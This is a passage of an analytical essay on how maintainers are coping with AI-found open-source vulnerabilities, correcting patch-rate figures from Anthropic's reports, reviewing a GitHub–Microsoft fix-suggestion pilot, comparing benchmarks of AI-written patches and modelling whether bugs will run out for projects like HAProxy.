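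The second delay is on the maintainers' side. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard's first figures, which appear in an oss-security mailing list message archived by Openwall (2026). By November, maintainers were patching about 23 a week, but new reports were arriving much faster. The number of reported bugs without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

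SecurityWeek quotes three explanations that Anthropic gave in May for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day period before publication, some projects had fixed bugs without announcing it, and Mythos was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 bugs reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of them in more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals.

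The time limit still matters for the newer reports, though. More than half of the reported findings entered Anthropic's public ledger after early September, so many maintainers had received them only weeks before the November count. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs in January 2027. Others may rediscover a bug, which is a good reason to shorten the limit, but doing so won't help maintainers who already couldn't fix a bug in time.

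### Tarreau's 0.5%

Tarreau compares his own experience with Anthropic's data. He writes that, according to that data, maintainers had fixed only 0.5% of 7,300 vulnerabilities, which would be about 37. The figure is wrong, and the correct one depends on what one counts.

| Fixes counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% |
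| 629 patches on the dashboard | 5,087 reported findings | 12.4% |

He probably took the numerator from one statistic and the denominator from another. A week before the essay came out, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that 7,349 findings were in the ledger and that the 217 fixes were "less than 0.5%" of all the vulnerabilities claimed. That percentage uses the 37,966 candidates, and even then it is slightly too low. A different 0.5% appears in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article. It attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year.

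The share of all 7,349 entries that have been fixed is also the wrong measure of maintainers' work. The ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In November it included 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and 193 that Anthropic had not yet sent to anybody.

The gap between 217 and 629 fixes probably arises because the ledger marks a bug as fixed only after its disclosure period ends, and lists other patched bugs as "disclosed". Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could count the projects behind the ledger's fixed findings, and Anthropic reveals a finding's project only when the disclosure period ends. The totals also fit this reading, since the ledger's 4,866 disclosed and 217 fixed findings add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reported findings.

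This also weakens VulnCheck's most striking claim, that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while only 15 more got fixed. The 15 is the increase in fixes recorded in the ledger. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity cited in September to 629.

VulnCheck is also mistaken about the duplicates, which rose suddenly from two to more than 1,600. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of its own findings. The rise therefore shows that its models had reported many bugs twice, which wastes maintainers' time. It is little evidence for VulnCheck's interpretation, that other people were finding the bugs while Anthropic held them back.

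Tarreau's underlying point still holds after these corrections. Even 12.4% is low, and by Garrity's September count, it isn't easy to use the severity ratings to choose what to fix first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, but they kept the critical rating for only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical.

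Only a small share of the bugs found have been fixed, but the rest may not all be equally dangerous. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. But those CVEs are public and many have fixes, so the count cannot show how attackers would use the bugs that are still secret.

### GitHub and Microsoft's pilot

Anthropic's figures leave open whether maintainers would fix more if they got better reports. GitHub and Microsoft tried this with the 99 reports that Wolf and Cochran describe. A Taiwanese article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), explains the method:

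1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code of six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real, and worked out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the suggested fix.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in a release. Neither company seems to have published an acceptance rate. The maintainers presumably accepted the 55 they fixed, but the other 44 may include rejected reports as well as ones still waiting.

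The pilot's share of fixes, 56%, is more than four times Anthropic's 12.4%. The pilot sent about 16 reports to each project and Anthropic an average of seven or eight, so the difference can't be explained by projects in the pilot having fewer reports to handle. Better reports are a plausible cause, but there are others. All six projects had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so their maintainers may have had more time or more interest. The pilot also had no comparison group that received the raw findings. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so it had a reason to present them well.

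An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report before starting on a fix had usually taken 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with checked suggestions made this much more efficient. The work shifted to Microsoft's staff, who spent about two days per project on checks. That comes to roughly an hour for each report sent if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days.

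Tarreau's colleague did this for HAProxy with the first Mythos findings. It works, but it needs paid experts, and six projects are very few. A filter that keeps fewer than one finding in twenty would leave at most about 20 reports from HAProxy's backlog. Tarreau would still want to see many of the discarded findings, because the filter selects for vulnerabilities and he also wants to fix ordinary bugs.

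The 14 released fixes are a better measure of safety than the 55, because most users cannot install a fix before its release. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. Preparing releases also takes some of that time.

### Can AI write the fixes?

If maintainers lack time, AI models could also write the fixes. How often they succeed depends heavily on what counts as success. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an Open Source Security Foundation guide for developers, Wheeler compares three attempts to measure their success rate.

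The password-manager company 1Password tested how well AI models fix complex vulnerabilities, whose fixes span several files, functions or code paths. Only 26.0% of the models' fixes fully removed the vulnerability without materially changing how the program behaved. Another 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. The remaining fifth presumably removed the vulnerability but changed the program's behaviour.

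The security firm Trail of Bits objected that the test was unfair. Some prompts told the model to apply the wrong fix or forbade it from running tests, and 1Password had used only the default reasoning settings, not the highest ones. Trail of Bits reviewed the patches itself, leaving out cases in which the model seemed to have copied the project's real fix, and found that 86% (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

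A patch counts towards the 86% if it stops one particular attack, but it counts towards the 26% only if it stops every variant of the attack and leaves everything else working. For example, a model could have fixed HAProxy's HTTP/3 bug from March by removing the faulty shortcut completely. Spagnuolo's reproducer would then have failed, so the patch would have passed the easier test, but some legitimate requests would have hung forever.

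Trail of Bits itself says that 86% greatly overstates the share of complete fixes. Its criticism of the prompts still matters, because even a capable model will fail if it follows an instruction to apply the wrong fix. Under fair conditions, the share of complete fixes is probably between the two figures.

PatchBench is the most relevant of the three to HAProxy, because its 213 tasks are in C and C++. It is designed to prevent models from reciting memorised fixes, and it checks that each patch removes the vulnerability itself and keeps the program working. Models succeeded about half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

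Whether a 59% success rate saves a maintainer time depends on how long he takes to review a patch compared with writing one. Suppose he needs *w* hours to write the fix himself and *r* hours to review the model's patch, which is good with probability *p*. If the patch is bad, he writes the fix himself. With the model he spends *r* + (1 − *p*)*w* hours on average, so he saves time only if *r* is less than *pw*. Reviewing therefore has to take less than about three fifths of the time that writing would at a 59% success rate, and less than about a quarter at 26%.

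1Password's researchers argue that complex vulnerabilities fail this condition, because reviewing a patch for one often requires understanding the code at least as well as writing a correct fix would. But a patch that adds a missing check on a single line takes minutes to review and does little harm if it is wrong.

The calculation assumes that a bad patch is worthless, but even a bad patch can expose a false positive or point to the right function. Still, someone who knows the code has to approve every fix, so AI-written patches can reduce the maintainers' work but cannot yet replace it.

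### Will the bugs run out?

A simple calculation can test Tarreau's prediction that there will eventually be nothing left to attack.

A hypothetical program starts with 1,000 bugs, and its developers find and fix 10% of the remaining bugs every month. The table shows what happens if they also add a fixed number of new bugs each month.

| New bugs per month | Bugs after 1 year | After 2 years | In the long run |
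|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 426 | 264 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 1,359 | 1,460 | 1,500 |

In the long run, the number of bugs approaches the number added each month divided by the share fixed each month. With 20 new bugs a month and 10% fixed, that is 200. If AI doubled the share fixed to 20%, it would be 100. Better tools can make software much safer, but the number of bugs can reach zero only if developers stop changing the program or change it without mistakes.

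The example is too optimistic. It assumes the last bugs are as easy to find as the first, but people and models find the easy ones first. It also leaves out the new bugs that bad fixes introduce.

HAProxy probably resembles the second row. It is a mature program with strict reviewers, and Tarreau reports that it now has fewer bugs than older versions did. He gives no count, and nobody can count undiscovered bugs, but he is in a good position to judge.

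Software in general may be closer to the last two rows. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Many pull requests never become part of a program, so these figures don't measure new bugs. But Wheeler warns that AI models tend to write insecure code because they learned from so much of it. If developers merge more code without reviewing it more carefully, the inflow of bugs will rise.

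CVE counts don't yet show whether AI is clearing out a large stock of old bugs or developers are adding bugs faster than before. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 by 29 October, 125.3% more than by the same date in 2025, but either cause could explain that increase. If Tarreau is right, the number of serious new CVEs in mature programs should eventually fall even though people keep searching. A fall in one project such as HAProxy or curl would be better evidence than the worldwide total, which also grows whenever people publish more software.

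Fixing every bug in a program's newest version would still leave attackers plenty of targets, because people keep running older versions. According to HAProxy's November bulletin, versions based on 2.7, 2.9 and 3.1 have the flaws but will not get fixes, since the developers no longer support those branches. Anyone still running them has to move to a newer branch to get the fixes. Anthropic similarly notes that the release of its 629 patches does not guarantee that many people have installed them.

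Tarreau's prediction is therefore plausible if it means that well-maintained programs will become much harder to attack, but wrong if it means that nothing will be left to attack.

### Does fixing slow down new features?

Tarreau also says that all this work "definitely impacts the speed" at which HAProxy gets new features, and a rough calculation supports him. HAProxy's developers publish a major version about every six months. Five people working full-time would have about 5,200 hours in that period, and the 600 to 800 hours from the two-hour estimate would take up 12% to 15% of them. The share could be higher, because the core team may be smaller and these hours cover only the reports already waiting in November. New features already come last among the developers' activities, so the lost time would most obviously come from them.

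The release dates show no such delay. Version 3.5 came out on 2 December 2026, only about a week later in the year than version 3.3 had in 2025. But this is weak evidence against Tarreau. He said that progress on features was slower, not that releases were late, and a team that releases on a schedule can meet its date by leaving features out.

HAProxy's release history shows signs of heavy maintenance work. By 19 November, version 3.3 had received eighteen maintenance releases in just under a year, about one every three weeks. That day, the developers had to release fixed versions of six branches. Some of this work would have happened without AI, since every new branch needs many fixes in its first year.

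HAProxy's changelogs allow a more direct test, because the developers label bug fixes separately from other changes. If AI reports are taking developers' time away from features, the share of fixes should have risen between 3.3 and 3.5, and the number of changes that add features should have fallen. Tarreau does not give these numbers. They would also need careful interpretation, because one feature can be split into fifty small changes and a one-line fix may have taken a week of investigation. Changelogs also omit reports that the developers study and reject, which are much of what he complains about.

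His claim is probably true, but nobody outside the team can say how large the effect is. The delay also benefits users who mainly want a load balancer that stays up. New features are a main source of new bugs, so a team that spends a year fixing old code instead of adding to it removes existing bugs and introduces fewer new ones.
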